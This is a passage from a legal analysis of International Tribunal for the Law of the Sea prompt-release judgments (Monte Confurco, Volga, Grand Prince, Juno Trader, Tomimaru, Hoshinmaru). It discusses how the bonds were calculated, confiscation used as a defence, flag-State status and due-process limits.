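The French court had presumed that the master caught all his undeclared fish in the zone. A French scientist supported this, testifying that the water where the master claimed to have fished was 3,000 to 4,000 metres deep, too deep for toothfish. Seychelles answered that Spanish crews fish for toothfish down to 2,700 metres, but that is still shallower than the water the master described. The judges acknowledged that, on the scientist's evidence, some of the fish probably came from the zone. They still found no adequate basis for assuming that all of the catch,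 or a substantial part of it, did.

### The balance of interests and the seized fish

In this judgment the Tribunal also said that a "guiding criterion" for a reasonable bond is the balance between the flag State's interest in prompt release and the detaining State's interest in having the master appear in court and collecting any penalties. The judges treat the detaining State's laws and court decisions as relevant facts, so they consider the penalties in domestic law but need not accept the amount a domestic court bases on them.

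The judges added that the *Camouco* list of factors was not complete and that they did not intend to fix the weight of each one. The form of the bond matters as well as the amount, so a small sum payable only in cash might be less reasonable than a larger one that a bank can guarantee.

Estimates of the ship's value ran from about US$345,000 to the French surveyor's 15 million francs, or roughly US$2 million. The judges accepted the lowest because it matched the ship's 1999 sale price. That is about 2.6 million francs at the exchange rate implied elsewhere in the judgment, so the fish, at 9 million francs, was worth more than three times as much as the ship.

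The Tribunal set the total security at 18 million francs. France already held the fish, so the judges counted its value as half of that amount and required a bank guarantee for the other 9 million. France could call on the guarantee only if the value of the fish did not cover what the French courts finally awarded. The owner therefore had to provide 9 million francs in new security instead of 56.4 million.

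The judges did not explain how they reached 18 million either. That sum would cover the ship, at 2.6 million, plus the maximum fine for an illegal catch of about 30 tonnes, a fifth of the fish on board. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the judges had 30 tonnes in mind.

Counting the fish as security drew sharp criticism. *The "Volga" Case*, an address by Nelson (2004) as President of the Tribunal, quotes Judge Jesus, who had dissented because a domestic court might confiscate the fish as part of the penalty. It also quotes James Crawford, who argued for Australia in the later *Volga* case and compared the owner to a burglar offering the stolen family silver as his bond.

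Crawford's comparison assumes that the owner is guilty, which no court had yet decided. If the ship caught the fish outside the French zone, the fish was the owner's property and France was holding real security. Jesus's point is harder to answer. If a French court found that the fish came from the zone, it could confiscate the fish and impose a fine. France would have used half of its security on the confiscation and have only 9 million left for the fine and the ship, so its security would be weakest when the offence was most serious.

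### The Volga: a tracking device and a good-behaviour bond

The last of the three cases began on 7 February 2002, when an Australian naval helicopter put a boarding party on the Russian ship *Volga* near Heard Island and the McDonald Islands. According to ITLOS's *The "Volga" Case* (2002), Australia thought the ship was still in its EEZ, but later calculations put it a few hundred metres outside when the helicopter first contacted it. The navy took the ship to Fremantle, in Western Australia. The authorities charged three Spanish officers with illegal fishing. The master died in hospital in March before being charged. In May the authorities sold the catch and bait for A$1,932,579 and held the money in trust.

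In July the Australian Fisheries Management Authority told the owner that it wanted A$3,332,500 to release the ship:

| Item | Australia's demand | The Tribunal's bond |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ship, fuel, lubricants and fishing gear | A$1,920,000 | A$1,920,000 |
| Possible fines on the three officers | A$412,500 | nothing |
| Good behaviour until the court case ended | A$1,000,000 | nothing |
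| Total | A$3,332,500 | A$1,920,000 |

The owner offered A$500,000. Russia applied to the Tribunal on 2 December, almost ten months after the arrest, and the judges ruled on 23 December. This time they explained how they reached their figure. Neither side disputed the value of the ship and its equipment, and the judges found it reasonable for Australia to ask for security equal to that full value.

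The Tribunal dropped the amount for fines because of an Australian court decision that arrived during its deliberations. The decision allowed the three officers to go home to Spain on bail deposits totalling A$245,000, so the Tribunal held that a further bond for them "would serve no practical purpose". The maximum fines came to A$1.1 million, well above the deposits.

In *Volga*, Russia relied on the *Monte Confurco* judgment to argue that the money from the catch should count towards the bond. The judges disagreed, because Australia already held that money and needed no bond to secure it. The bond had to cover only the ship and possible fines. The proceeds would also go to whoever won in the Australian courts. Nelson accepted that the Tribunal had changed its approach. Anderson (2002), who dissented in both cases, called this part of the judgment a positive development. The new approach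 avoids the difficulty Jesus had identified, because confiscating the catch no longer reduces the security for anything else.

### Why only financial security counts

The A$1 million for good behaviour was new. Australia would hold it until the domestic case ended, to guarantee that the *Volga* carried a working vessel monitoring system, which reports a ship's position. The money would also guarantee that the ship obeyed the conservation rules of CCAMLR, the international commission that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. Australia also made release conditional on the ship carrying the monitoring system and on information about its ultimate owners. It argued that the system would prevent more illegal fishing after release, and that it was entitled to know whom it was dealing with in such a large transaction.

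The Tribunal held that such conditions cannot be part of the "bond or other security" in Article 73(2). It did not decide whether a coastal State may impose them under its other powers in the EEZ.

Article 73(2) does not contain the word "financial", but the judges read it together with Article 292 and the two pollution provisions on release, which do. They also pointed to Article 226(1)(c), which lets a State refuse to release a ship that threatens serious damage to the marine environment, or send it to a repair yard. From this they inferred that when the Convention's drafters wanted to allow conditions beyond a bond, they wrote them in. A court can judge in financial terms whether a sum is reasonable, and the judges thought that adding other kinds of conditions would defeat the purpose of the procedure.

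The wording can also be read the other way, since drafters who put "financial" in three provisions and left it out of the fourth may have meant the fourth to be wider. The argument from purpose seems stronger to me, because a State that could add conditions freely could hold a ship indefinitely by setting one its owner could not meet.

That argument does not dispose of the A$1 million, which is certainly financial. The judges rejected it on a different ground. Article 73 concerns enforcement against violations that a ship has allegedly already committed, and a bond under it secures the outcome of that case. A good-behaviour bond is meant to prevent future violations. (A provider State that wanted to restrict how a beneficiary State used released AI weights would face a similar objection.)

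### Should organised illegal fishing raise the bond?

Two judges, Anderson and Ivan Shearer, dissented from the release order and the amount. Shearer was an Australian law professor whom Australia had chosen as *judge ad hoc*, a judge who sits for one case only. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer*, Shearer (2002) would have upheld Australia's bond and all its terms. He argued that the judges should have given more weight to the facts and surrounding circumstances.

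France had already made a similar argument in *Monte Confurco*, calling the general context of unlawful fishing in the region fundamental, but the Tribunal merely took note of it. Australia pressed the point harder, saying that illegal fishing had seriously depleted toothfish stocks and that this justified its heavy penalties and high bonds.

According to Nelson, Shearer wrote that many fish stocks had declined catastrophically since States concluded the Convention in 1982. In his view, judges should therefore read "bond" and "financial security" generously enough to allow for the measures, including modern technology, that coastal States need to deter "the plundering of the living resources of the sea". The *Volga* figures show why a coastal State might agree that the balance struck in 1982 no longer protects it well enough. The catch and bait on board were worth slightly more than the ship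 and its equipment, so an owner who got the ship back might recover a good part of the bond from one more fishing voyage.

The majority said that it understood the international concern and appreciated States' efforts to address it, but that its task was to decide whether the bond was reasonable, while the Australian courts dealt with the charges. It would judge the gravity of the offences by the penalties in Australian law. Nelson, who had voted with the majority, acknowledged that circumstances had changed to some extent since the negotiations, but said that a court's job is to interpret a treaty, not revise it.

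The rule against deciding the merits supports the majority. If the bond is raised because a ship belongs to an organised illegal fleet, someone has to decide whether it does, and the domestic court has not yet tried the case. If the bond is raised simply because illegal fishing is common in the area, an innocent owner must post a larger bond because of what others have done. The majority also applied this rule against Russia, which wanted a lower bond because Australia had boarded the ship on the high seas and, according to Russia, had not first ordered it to stop. The judges held that the circumstances of the seizure were not relevant to release.

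Even so, Shearer had some reason to complain that the Tribunal had been extremely reserved about the facts. In *Monte Confurco*, the judges had examined the evidence closely enough to reject the French court's assumption about the catch, which helped the owner. It is not obvious why they could examine evidence that lowers a bond but hardly any that might raise it. They could have considered evidence about the *Volga* itself without taking a position on illegal fishing in general.

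A coastal State that regards illegal fishing as more serious can still raise its fines. The judges measure gravity by the penalties in domestic law, so higher fines should raise the bonds that the Tribunal considers reasonable. But this also means that two factors on the *Camouco* list, gravity and penalties, are largely the same, and the detaining State's legislature controls both.

### Can anyone predict the figure?

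An obvious criticism of these judgments is that a list of factors without weights does not tell a shipowner or a coastal State what the bond will be. The results vary a good deal:

| | Camouco | Monte Confurco | Volga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag State's final proposal | 0.95 million francs | 2.2 million francs | A$0.5 million |
| Detaining State's bond | 20 million francs | 56.4 million francs | A$3.33 million |
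| Security set by the Tribunal | 8 million francs | 18 million francs, half of it the seized fish | A$1.92 million |
| Tribunal's figure as a share of the detaining State's | 40% | 32% | 58% |
| New security from the owner, compared with the ship's value | about 2 times | about 3.5 times | about equal |

(The last row uses the replacement value for the *Camouco*, the value that the judges accepted for the *Monte Confurco*, and the value of the ship with its equipment for the *Volga*.)

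The *Monte Confurco* case is the best evidence for the criticism. The court on Réunion had evidently read the *Camouco* judgment, because it repeated nearly all of the Tribunal's factors in its own ruling. But it still set a bond three times as high as the one the Tribunal then set. If a court that applies the list in good faith can differ that much from the Tribunal, the list gives little guidance. And since the Tribunal's figure fell between the two sides' figures every time, each side has a reason to open with an extreme figure.

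France and Australia both argued for a firmer rule from the French text of Article 73(2), which requires a *suffisante* (sufficient) security where the English has "reasonable". Australia's Solicitor-General argued that, when several outcomes are possible, the bond should secure the maximum. This would make bonds easier to predict and much higher. The Tribunal never ruled on the argument, but in all three cases it set less than the maximum the detaining State might have won. Nelson thought that the French word added nothing, since the French text of Article 292 also uses "reasonable" to describe the bond.

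He also defended the Tribunal's discretion. The judges had deliberately left the list open and unweighted, and he quoted the International Court of Justice's view that what is reasonable "must depend on the particular circumstances". The three cases give his view some support. A bond set at a fixed multiple of the ship's value would have been too low for the *Monte Confurco*, a cheap ship with a very valuable cargo. If the bond were instead a fixed share of the maximum fine, the detaining State could choose the amount by changing its law.

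A formula would not have prevented the dispute over the *Monte Confurco*. France and Seychelles already agreed on the formula for the fine and disagreed about the tonnage to put into it. So the Tribunal's failure to say how much weight each factor carries seems to me a smaller problem than its failure to show its arithmetic. The judges could have kept their discretion and still told France how many tonnes they thought it reasonable to assume, and how much of the 18 million francs was for the ship. They did something like this in the *Volga* case, where the judgment shows which items they allowed and which they struck out. A coastal State's lawyers could use that judgment to set the next bond. From the *Camouco* judgment they could learn only that 20 million francs was too much and 8 million was not. The Tribunal again chose a figure of its own in the *Hoshinmaru* case of 2007.

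## Grand Prince, Juno Trader and Tomimaru, 2001 to 2007: when the ship is confiscated before the ruling

In the *Camouco*, *Monte Confurco* and *Volga* cases, the detaining State accepted that the ship belonged to someone else, and the parties argued over the bond for its release. But many States' fisheries laws allow the authorities to confiscate a ship used for illegal fishing. The State can then argue that the ship is its own property and that it is no longer detaining a foreign ship. If that defence succeeds, a State can avoid Article 292 by confiscating ships quickly.

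The Convention does not settle whether a coastal State can avoid releasing a ship on bond by confiscating it first. Article 73 does not list confiscation among the penalties it forbids, so one can argue that it leaves confiscation to the coastal State. But the right to release on bond would mean little if the State could take the ship permanently before anyone had a chance to post a bond. Grand Prince, Juno Trader and Tomimaru all raised the question between 2001 and 2007, and the Tribunal answered it only in Tomimaru.

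### The Grand Prince: eleven days from bond to confiscation

According to ITLOS's *The "Grand Prince" Case (Belize v. France)* (2001), a French frigate boarded the Belize-flagged fishing ship *Grand Prince* on 26 December 2000 in the exclusive economic zone of the Kerguelen Islands. The ship had about 18 tonnes of toothfish aboard. The navy brought it to Réunion on 9 January 2001, where the master admitted to fishing illegally but said he had done so only on the day of the arrest.

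On 12 January a court at Saint-Paul set a bond of 11.4 million French francs. It counted 9 million for possible fines, the amount the French scale in the *Monte Confurco* case gives for 18 tonnes. It valued the ship at 13 million, though Belize later put the market price at about 2.4 million. On 23 January, before anyone had posted the bond, a criminal court at Saint-Denis convicted the master. It fined him only 200,000 francs because he and the owners had cooperated, but it confiscated the ship, its gear and the catch. It made the ship's confiscation enforceable at once, even if the owners appealed.

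The owners appealed, and the appeal court set the hearing for 13 September. On 19 February they offered a bank guarantee for the full 11.4 million. The Saint-Paul court refused it three days later because the confiscation had ended its power to release the ship.

Belize applied to the Tribunal on 21 March. It called the confiscation a "trick" and said that Article 73 would become a "dead letter" if States could do this. France replied that the Convention lets coastal States choose their penalties, except imprisonment and corporal punishment. France also argued that its court had already decided the merits, which Article 292(3) bars the Tribunal from deciding. It thought this so clear that it asked the judges to reject the application without a hearing, but they declined.

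Belize could have applied sooner, but the judgment would probably still have come after the confiscation. The 10 days for agreeing on a court ended on 5 January, while the ship was still on its way to Réunion. Under the Tribunal's 1997 time limits, then still in force, the judgment on an application filed that day could have come as late as 26 January, three days after the confiscation.

### Who was the flag State?

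The Tribunal did not rule on any of this. By 12 votes to 9, it found that it had no jurisdiction because Belize had not proved that it was the flag State on the day of the application. The judges had five main documents on the point:

| Date | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2000 | Provisional navigation licence from Belize's shipping registry | Valid until 29 December 2000 |
| 4 January 2001 | Note from Belize's foreign ministry to a French embassy | Belize was striking the ship off its register, "effective today", for a second reported violation |
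| 15 March 2001 | Letter from Belize's Attorney General authorising the application | The ship was "of Belize flag" |
| 26 March 2001 | Letter from the registry to France's honorary consul | The registry was cancelling the registration when the owners asked for a chance to go to the Tribunal, and would decide after the ruling |
| 30 March 2001 | Certificate from the registry | The ship was "still considered as registered", although its licence had expired |

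The majority put the initial burden of proof on the applicant and found that these papers contradicted one another. The licence had run out three days after the arrest, and nobody claimed that the owners had tried to extend it. The note of 4 January took effect that day, so the registry could not later treat it as only a plan. The majority thought the words "still considered as registered" contained "an element of fiction". The registry had also written both letters after the application, apparently to let the owners bring their case.

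Caminos, Marotta Rangel and colleagues (2001), in *Dissenting Opinion*, agreed that the Tribunal must satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction, and that it may have to raise the question on its own initiative. But they noted that France had not questioned Belize's status as flag State in the proceedings. France produced the note of 4 January on the last day of the hearing, but based its case on the confiscation.

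The dissenters could also have cited the *Saiga*, whose flag the Tribunal accepted even though the ship's registration had lapsed. But Saint Vincent had acted as the *Saiga*'s flag State throughout, whereas Belize had told France in writing that it was removing the *Grand Prince* from its register. The majority's conclusion is reasonable on these documents. It is less clear why the judges did not ask Belize for an extract from its register. They considered seeking clarification but decided against it because the two sides disputed only the legal effect of the documents. Yet they had two weeks between the hearing and the judgment, enough time for a quick request like the one they later made in the *Volga* case.

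Under the ruling, a flag State that strikes a ship off its register while the ship is under arrest gives up its right to apply for the ship's release. This is awkward for States that police their own fleets, because deregistration is one of the few penalties they can impose from a distance. The judges also commended Belize's efforts against illegal fishing.

### The Juno Trader: a change of owner announced by letter

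Three years later Guinea-Bissau tried to use the *Grand Prince* ruling. According to ITLOS's *The "Juno Trader" Case (Saint Vincent and the Grenadines v. Guinea-Bissau)* (2004), the *Juno Trader* was a refrigerated cargo ship registered in Saint Vincent. Guinea-Bissau's navy stopped it in the country's EEZ on 26 September 2004, after shooting that injured a crewman. The ship was carrying 1,183.8 tonnes of frozen fish and 112 tonnes of fish meal, which Saint Vincent said it had taken on from a sister ship in Mauritanian waters. Mauritania confirmed the transfer, and every package in the photographs bore the sister ship's number. Guinea-Bissau's inspectors reported finding the *Juno Trader* at anchor beside a fishing vessel, with a cargo of species found in local waters.

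On 19 October a government commission fined the ship €175,398 and the master €8,770, and declared the fish State property. Under Guinea-Bissau's law, seized property passes to the State if the fine is not paid in time. The owner paid the master's fine without admitting liability. On 1 November its local agent asked for 15 more days to pay the ship's fine, as the law allowed.

Saint Vincent applied to the Tribunal on 18 November, the same day the owner posted a €50,000 guarantee. Five days later a court in Bissau suspended the commission's whole decision. But the fisheries inspectorate wrote to the agent on 3 December, three days before the main hearing, that the ship had belonged to Guinea-Bissau since 5 November.

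That date was 13 days before Saint Vincent applied for the ship's release. Guinea-Bissau therefore argued that Saint Vincent, like Belize, was not the flag State at the time of the application. Guinea-Bissau also argued that it was not detaining the ship, because an owner does not detain its own property.

The judges unanimously rejected both arguments because the court in Bissau had suspended the fine, so there could be no penalty for not paying it. They added that, "whatever may be the effect" of a definitive change of ownership on a ship's nationality, nothing in this case showed a definitive change of nationality. This left open what would have happened if the local court had not intervened. In *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS)*, a note on the later *Tomimaru* case, Lathrop (2007) counts both *Grand Prince* and *Juno Trader* as cases in which the Tribunal avoided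 the question of confiscation.

### The bond, the passports and "considerations of humanity"

Guinea-Bissau had never asked for a bond, and it had not responded to the €50,000 guarantee, even to tell the owner it was too low. At the hearing it asked for at least €1,227,214, while Saint Vincent wanted the ship released without any security. The Tribunal set the security at €308,770, about a quarter of Guinea-Bissau's figure. This consisted of the master's €8,770 fine, which Guinea-Bissau already had, and a €300,000 bank guarantee.

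As in the *Camouco* case, the judges did not explain how they calculated the amount of the guarantee. They said they considered the ship's value, between US$460,000 and US$800,000, and the state of the cargo. The fish had sold for about US$460,000 in September, but after more than two months in cold storage off Bissau it might have lost most of its value. The judges were more specific about the form of the guarantee, which had to come from a bank with a presence in Guinea-Bissau or an arrangement with a bank there. Guinea-Bissau had asked for this, so it had one fewer possible reason to reject the guarantee.

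According to Saint Vincent, Guinea-Bissau still had six crew members' passports on 7 December. On 15 December, during the judges' deliberations, Guinea-Bissau wrote that it had returned all the passports and that the crew could leave. The judges recorded this undertaking and ordered that the crew be free to leave "without any conditions", although the ship's release depended on the bond.

In the same judgment, the Tribunal held that the duty of prompt release "includes elementary considerations of humanity and due process of law". The judges reasoned that they had to read the paragraph on release together with the rest of Article 73, and added that the word "reasonable" shows a concern for fairness.

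The judges did not say what these considerations require, and it is hard to tell what difference the phrase made. Under the reasoning in the *Saiga* case, Guinea-Bissau was probably in breach already, because it had not notified Saint Vincent of the arrest and had kept the ship without naming a bond. The order about the crew comes closest to applying the phrase, since Article 73(2) on its own would let a State hold a crew until somebody posts the bond. But Guinea-Bissau had already promised to let the crew go.

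### The Tomimaru: a final ruling three days after the hearing

According to ITLOS's *The "Tomimaru" Case (Japan v. Russian Federation)* (2007), the Japanese trawler *Tomimaru* had a Russian licence to catch 1,163 tons of walleye pollack and 18 tons of herring in the western Bering Sea. Russian officers boarded it there on 31 October 2006. They first reported 5.5 tons of unrecorded pollack and later found halibut, ray and cod that the licence did not cover. The final count of illegal fish was about 62 tonnes.

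Russia opened a criminal case against the master and an administrative case against the owner, and held the ship in both. In the criminal case the prosecutor set a bond of 8.8 million roubles, about US$345,000. The owner did not pay it and asked the city court to set a bond in the administrative case too. On 19 December the court refused because the administrative code did not allow release on bond. On 28 December it fined the owner and confiscated the ship. An appeal court upheld the confiscation on 24 January 2007, and in April a federal agency entered the *Tomimaru* in the register of State property.

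In March the owner had asked Russia's Supreme Court to review the case. That request was still pending when Japan applied to the Tribunal on 6 July, 248 days after the arrest. On 26 July, three days after the hearing ended, Russia informed the judges that the Supreme Court had dismissed the owner's complaint. When the judges asked Japan for its comments, Japan no longer maintained that the confiscation was not final, but it asked them at least to address the matters of principle.

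On 6 August the Tribunal held unanimously that the application was *without object*, meaning there was nothing left to decide. It separated two issues that Guinea-Bissau had treated as one. Confiscation changes a ship's owner but does not automatically change its flag, so Japan remained the flag State and could still apply. But a final confiscation is not provisional, unlike a detention that a bond can end. Ordering the ship's release would have contradicted the Russian courts' decision on the merits, which Article 292(3) does not allow.

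The judges then set limits on this defence. A State must not use confiscation to upset the Convention's balance between coastal and flag States. It should not confiscate a ship in a way that prevents the owner from using the local courts or the flag State from using Article 292. The proceedings must also meet "international standards of due process of law", and a confiscation "decided in unjustified haste" would jeopardise Article 292. The Tribunal can still consider an application while any domestic proceedings are pending.

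The Tribunal also told flag States and owners to act within a reasonable time. Article 292 sets no deadline for applying, but after *Tomimaru* the last domestic ruling works as one, and the flag State does not know in advance when it will come.

### Can the limits be enforced?

The judges did not have to apply these limits, because Japan had not alleged a breach. Japan had argued that the procedure would lose all practical meaning if confiscation could defeat it, but not that this confiscation was rushed or unfair. No prompt release judgment since 2007 has tested the limits.

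A flag State that does allege abuse has to show within a month, at a hearing of about two days, that a foreign court behaved improperly, even though the Tribunal may not consider the merits of that court's case. France had already argued in *Grand Prince* that the Tribunal had no power under Article 292 to examine whether French proceedings were fair.

Judges can assess whether a trial was fair without assessing its result. They can often tell from the court file whether the owner received notice, had a chance to speak and could appeal, without deciding whether the ship fished illegally. Human rights law partly defines what fairness requires. The European Court of Human Rights requires that a person facing confiscation have a reasonable opportunity to put their case to the authorities, and in *G.I.E.M. v Italy* it stressed that the two sides must be on an equal footing. Its rulings can also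 clarify vague words about time. In *Rigopoulos v Spain*, the court accepted a delay of 16 days before a man arrested at sea saw a judge, because the arrest took place more than 5,500 kilometres from Spain.

On this view, the Tribunal would be applying the ordinary rule of reading a treaty in light of other international law that binds the parties. It would not be declaring a breach of human rights, which is outside its power under Article 292, or deciding whether confiscation was too harsh a penalty, which belongs to the merits.

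If the judges found an abuse, they would not need to annul the domestic judgment. Judge Tullio Treves wrote in *Juno Trader* that actions violating due process are abusive and cannot prevent an order for release. Judge Laing had gone further in *Grand Prince*, arguing that international law should not recognise a confiscation that shuts out the Tribunal "in intent or effect", even if it is valid under domestic law.

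Mensah, who had presided over the *Saiga* case, doubted the textual basis for these limits, observing that the Tribunal appears to have introduced into Article 292 requirements that are "not obviously apparent". He has a point, as the words "due process" appear nowhere in the Convention. But his objection is stronger against some limits than others. The rule that a State may not confiscate a ship to block an application hardly needs a separate source, because without it any State could avoid Article 292 by confiscating the ship. A general standard of fair trial is further from the text, and a detaining State could reasonably say that it never agreed to have the Tribunal review its courts.

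The dates in the three cases suggest how the better-founded limit might work:

| | Grand Prince | Juno Trader | Tomimaru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from arrest to confiscation | 28 | 40 (as claimed by Guinea-Bissau) | 58 |
| Days from arrest to application | 85 | 53 | 248 |
| Domestic case when the Tribunal ruled | appeal pending | decision suspended | finished |
| Result | no jurisdiction | release ordered | application without object |

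Under the present Rules, a flag State that applies as soon as it can gets a ruling about six weeks after the arrest. If a confiscation becomes final before then, the flag State never had a real chance to use Article 292, whatever the detaining State intended. The judges could check this from the dates alone. Laing's word "effect" points towards such a test, though the Tribunal has not adopted one.

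A test of motive would be much weaker, as *Grand Prince* shows. France could say that it moved fast because the master had confessed and there was nothing to investigate, and a quick trial normally benefits the accused. It would be hard to prove that this haste was "unjustified". But the owners lost the chance to free the ship, even though they later offered the full bond the first court had set. Under the later *Tomimaru* ruling, the confiscation would not have defeated Belize's application, because an appeal was pending, but Belize would still have had to prove that it was the ship's flag state.

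*Juno Trader* would have been an easier case even without the court in Bissau. The claimed transfer of the ship followed automatically from an unpaid fine, no judge had ordered it, and the owner learned of it four weeks after it supposedly happened.

Japan had much less to complain about. On 19 December the city court refused to set any bond, which gave Japan a strong ground for applying under the *Saiga* judgment, but Japan waited until July. If it had applied on 20 December, it could have expected a ruling by about 20 January, just before the appeal court upheld the confiscation.

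The Tribunal's choice of dates is still open to criticism. In *Grand Prince* and *Juno Trader* it asked who the flag State was on the day of the application, but in *Tomimaru* it relied on a court decision that arrived after the hearing had closed. If it had used the day of the application in *Tomimaru* too, the Supreme Court's review would still have been pending, and the judges could have considered whether to order release. However, Lathrop notes that the *Hoshinmaru* judgment, given the same day as *Tomimaru*, cited International Court of Justice decisions that support taking later events into account. It would also have been odd to order a State to release on bond a ship that its highest court had just finally confiscated.

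But the approach lets the detaining State's courts decide whether an application survives, even in the last days before judgment. Nobody suggested that the Russian Supreme Court had hurried because of the case in Hamburg. If another court did, the limits in *Tomimaru* might not help, because they apply to the decision to confiscate and barely address the timing of the last appeal. The Tribunal could disregard any domestic ruling made after an application, unless the detaining State shows that the application did not affect the ruling's date. The confiscated ship would usually still be in port, unlike the *Heroic Idun*, which its detaining State handed to another country in 2022.

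## Hoshinmaru, 2007: the procedure working as intended

On 6 July 2007, Japan applied for the release of both the *Tomimaru* and the *Hoshinmaru*, a salmon boat that Russia had arrested five weeks earlier. The Tribunal ruled on both ships on 6 August. Unlike the *Tomimaru*, the *Hoshinmaru* had been arrested recently, had not been confiscated by a court, and was returned to its owner.

### From arrest to release in 76 days

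According to ITLOS's *The "Hoshinmaru" Case (Japan v. Russian Federation)* (2007), Russia had licensed the ship to catch salmon and trout with drift nets in its exclusive economic zone from 15 May to 31 July. The licence covered 101.8 tons of sockeye salmon and 161.8 tons of the cheaper chum salmon. On 1 June a Russian patrol boat stopped the ship off Kamchatka. Inspectors found sockeye under a layer of chum in two holds, and the authorities later accused the master of recording about 20 tons of sockeye as chum. The patrol boat escorted the ship and its 17 Japanese crew to the port of Petropavlovsk-Kamchatskii.

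| Date in 2007 | Event | Days since the arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Japan asks Russia to release the ship on a reasonable bond, and repeats the request on 8 and 12 June | 5 |
| 6 July | Japan applies to the Tribunal | 35 |
| 13 July | Russia sets a bond of 25 million roubles (about US$980,000) | 42 |
| 19 to 23 July | Hearing, during which Russia lowers the bond to 22 million | 48 to 52 |
| 31 July | The fishing licence expires | 60 |
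| 6 August | The Tribunal sets the bond at 10 million | 66 |
| 16 August | Russia receives the money and releases the ship and crew | 76 |

The judges were unanimous on every point, including the amount of the bond, which ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Judgment in Case No 14* (2007) gives as about US$392,000. The owner paid on 15 August, and Russia released the ship on the day the money arrived. In the ITLOS press release *The "Hoshinmaru" Case (Japan v. Russian Federation)* (2007), the Tribunal noted the parties' "prompt compliance". Guinea had kept the *Saiga* for 80 days after receiving a guarantee. The judges left less to argue about in the *Hoshinmaru* case, because the owner could pay into a bank account that Russia named. Russia had also told Japan on 6 July that it would release the ship once somebody posted a bond.

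Even so, the *Hoshinmaru* lost the rest of its season, the kind of loss delegates had complained about in 1976. Its licence ran out six days before the judgment. If Japan had applied as soon as Article 292 allowed, and the later steps had taken the same time, Russia would have released the ship in the last third of July, with about a week of fishing left.

### Why the late bond did not end the case

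Russia argued that the application had lost its purpose on 13 July, when a bond was set, because Japan had complained that there was none. Japan replied that the bond was late and too high. Its advocate Vaughan Lowe, an Oxford professor, told the judges that it would be "absurd" to make Japan withdraw its application and file a nearly identical one about the amount. His speech is in ITLOS's *Minutes of Public Sittings* (2007).

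The Tribunal agreed with Japan. It accepted that events after the filing can leave a court with nothing to decide, as the final confiscation did in *Tomimaru*. But under the *Saiga* judgment, a flag State can also apply on the ground that a bond is unreasonable, and the Tribunal decides whether it is. The nature of the dispute was therefore unchanged, although it had narrowed to the amount of the bond.

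The opposite rule would have been easy to abuse, because a detaining State could have waited for an application, set an excessive bond and forced the flag State to restart a procedure that takes a month. Under the Tribunal's rule, a bond set after the application helps the detaining State only if the amount is reasonable. If Russia had asked for 10 million roubles on 13 July, Japan would have had little to dispute except the delay.

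Japan's chief representative, Ichiro Komatsu, said that Russia had set the bond only because of the case in Hamburg. He said Russia had arrested nine Japanese fishing boats between 2004 and 2006 and taken one to four months to release each. The dates partly support him, since Russia had not responded to Japan's requests in June but set an amount within a week of the application. However, a Russian inspector had ordered a valuation of the ship on 29 June, before Japan applied. Russia also blamed the master and the owner for the delay, and said that documents it had requested on 13 June arrived only on 4 July. The application probably led Russia to set the bond sooner, but Russia might have set one anyway.

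Russia's other objection was that the application was too vague, because it asked for release on whatever terms the Tribunal considered reasonable and named no sum. The judges saw no merit in this. Lowe had pointed out that if an applicant had to name a figure, the judges would technically have to refuse the request even if they disagreed with the figure by only a cent.

### How long may a State take to set a bond?

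Both States accepted that a detaining State must set a bond within a reasonable time, which depends on how complex the case is. The Tribunal confirmed this, noting that the Convention gives no number of days but that the purpose of Article 292 requires the time to be reasonable. The judges then turned to the amount of the bond without deciding whether Russia's six weeks had been too long. Cogliati-Bantz (2009), in a note on the two Japanese cases, points out that the judges did not address whether it was reasonable to set a bond only after Japan had applied to the Tribunal.

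Türk (2007), in *Declaration of Judge Türk*, was more specific and suggested a maximum of about one month from the detention, based on the 10 days in Article 292 and the Tribunal's own short time limits. If the flag State then challenged the bond, he thought the whole detention should last no more than about two months. He added that owners and flag States must also act quickly, and that a State should generally treat an international case as a last resort. In the *Camouco* case, Judge Vukas had wanted the detaining State to arrange the release within 10 days.

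By Türk's measure, Russia was about 12 days late with the bond, and the detention lasted two weeks too long. But his two months leave no time for the flag State to delay its application after seeing an excessive bond, or for the owner to pay, which took nine days here.

Giving the detaining State a month to set the bond is, in practice, fairly compatible with the flag State's right to apply after 10 days. A ruling on an application filed on the tenth day would come about 40 days after the arrest, so the detaining State would have had its month by then. But Türk was writing only for himself, and a detaining State can still say that the Tribunal has never fixed a limit.

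### How the judges dealt with the amount

Russia explained its figure item by item:

| Item | Roubles |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine on the master | 500,000 |
| Maximum fine on the owner (three times the value of the misreported fish) | 2,001,364 |
| Costs of the proceedings | 240,000 |
| Damage to fish stocks (6,342 sockeye at 1,250 roubles each) | 7,927,500 |
| Value of the ship | 11,350,000 |
| Total | about 22 million |

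Russia valued the same 20 tons of fish at about 667,000 roubles when calculating the owner's fine and at nearly 12 times that when calculating the damage.

Japan said the bond should be no more than 8 million roubles. Lowe argued that the ship had caught about 42.5 tons of sockeye, far below its limit, so the master had falsely recorded fish that he was entitled to catch. He also argued that the catch did no damage, since Russia must have set the limit at a level the stock could bear.

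Lowe also argued that a bond is security and not punishment, so it should cover only the penalties a court might realistically impose. A bank robber and an employee who takes a pencil home may both be guilty of theft, but nobody expects them to get the same sentence. On this view, the bond should include the ship's value only if a court might realistically confiscate the ship. Lucky (2007), in *Declaration of Judge Lucky*, similarly compared the bond to bail.

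Russia answered that fishing is legal only if the ship obeys all the rules, including those on reporting. It said the ship would have stolen the 20 tons if the inspectors had not looked under the chum.

This argument is stronger than Lowe allowed. A master who records sockeye as chum leaves that much of his sockeye quota unused on paper and can catch it again later. Lowe acknowledged that a ship could do this but said, correctly, that the *Hoshinmaru* had not. However, Russia had stopped the ship less than three weeks into an eleven-week season, when it still had plenty of its real quota left.

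The judges took a position between the two. They said the offence was neither minor nor purely technical, because a coastal State cannot manage its fish stocks without accurate catch reports. But the ship had a valid licence, unlike the ships in the earlier cases, and the two States cooperated closely on salmon. A bond should be proportionate to the gravity of the offence. The Tribunal therefore held that it was not reasonable to base the bond on the maximum penalties, or on confiscation of the ship "given the circumstances of this case". It also noted that Russia's regulations did not automatically include the ship's value in the bond.

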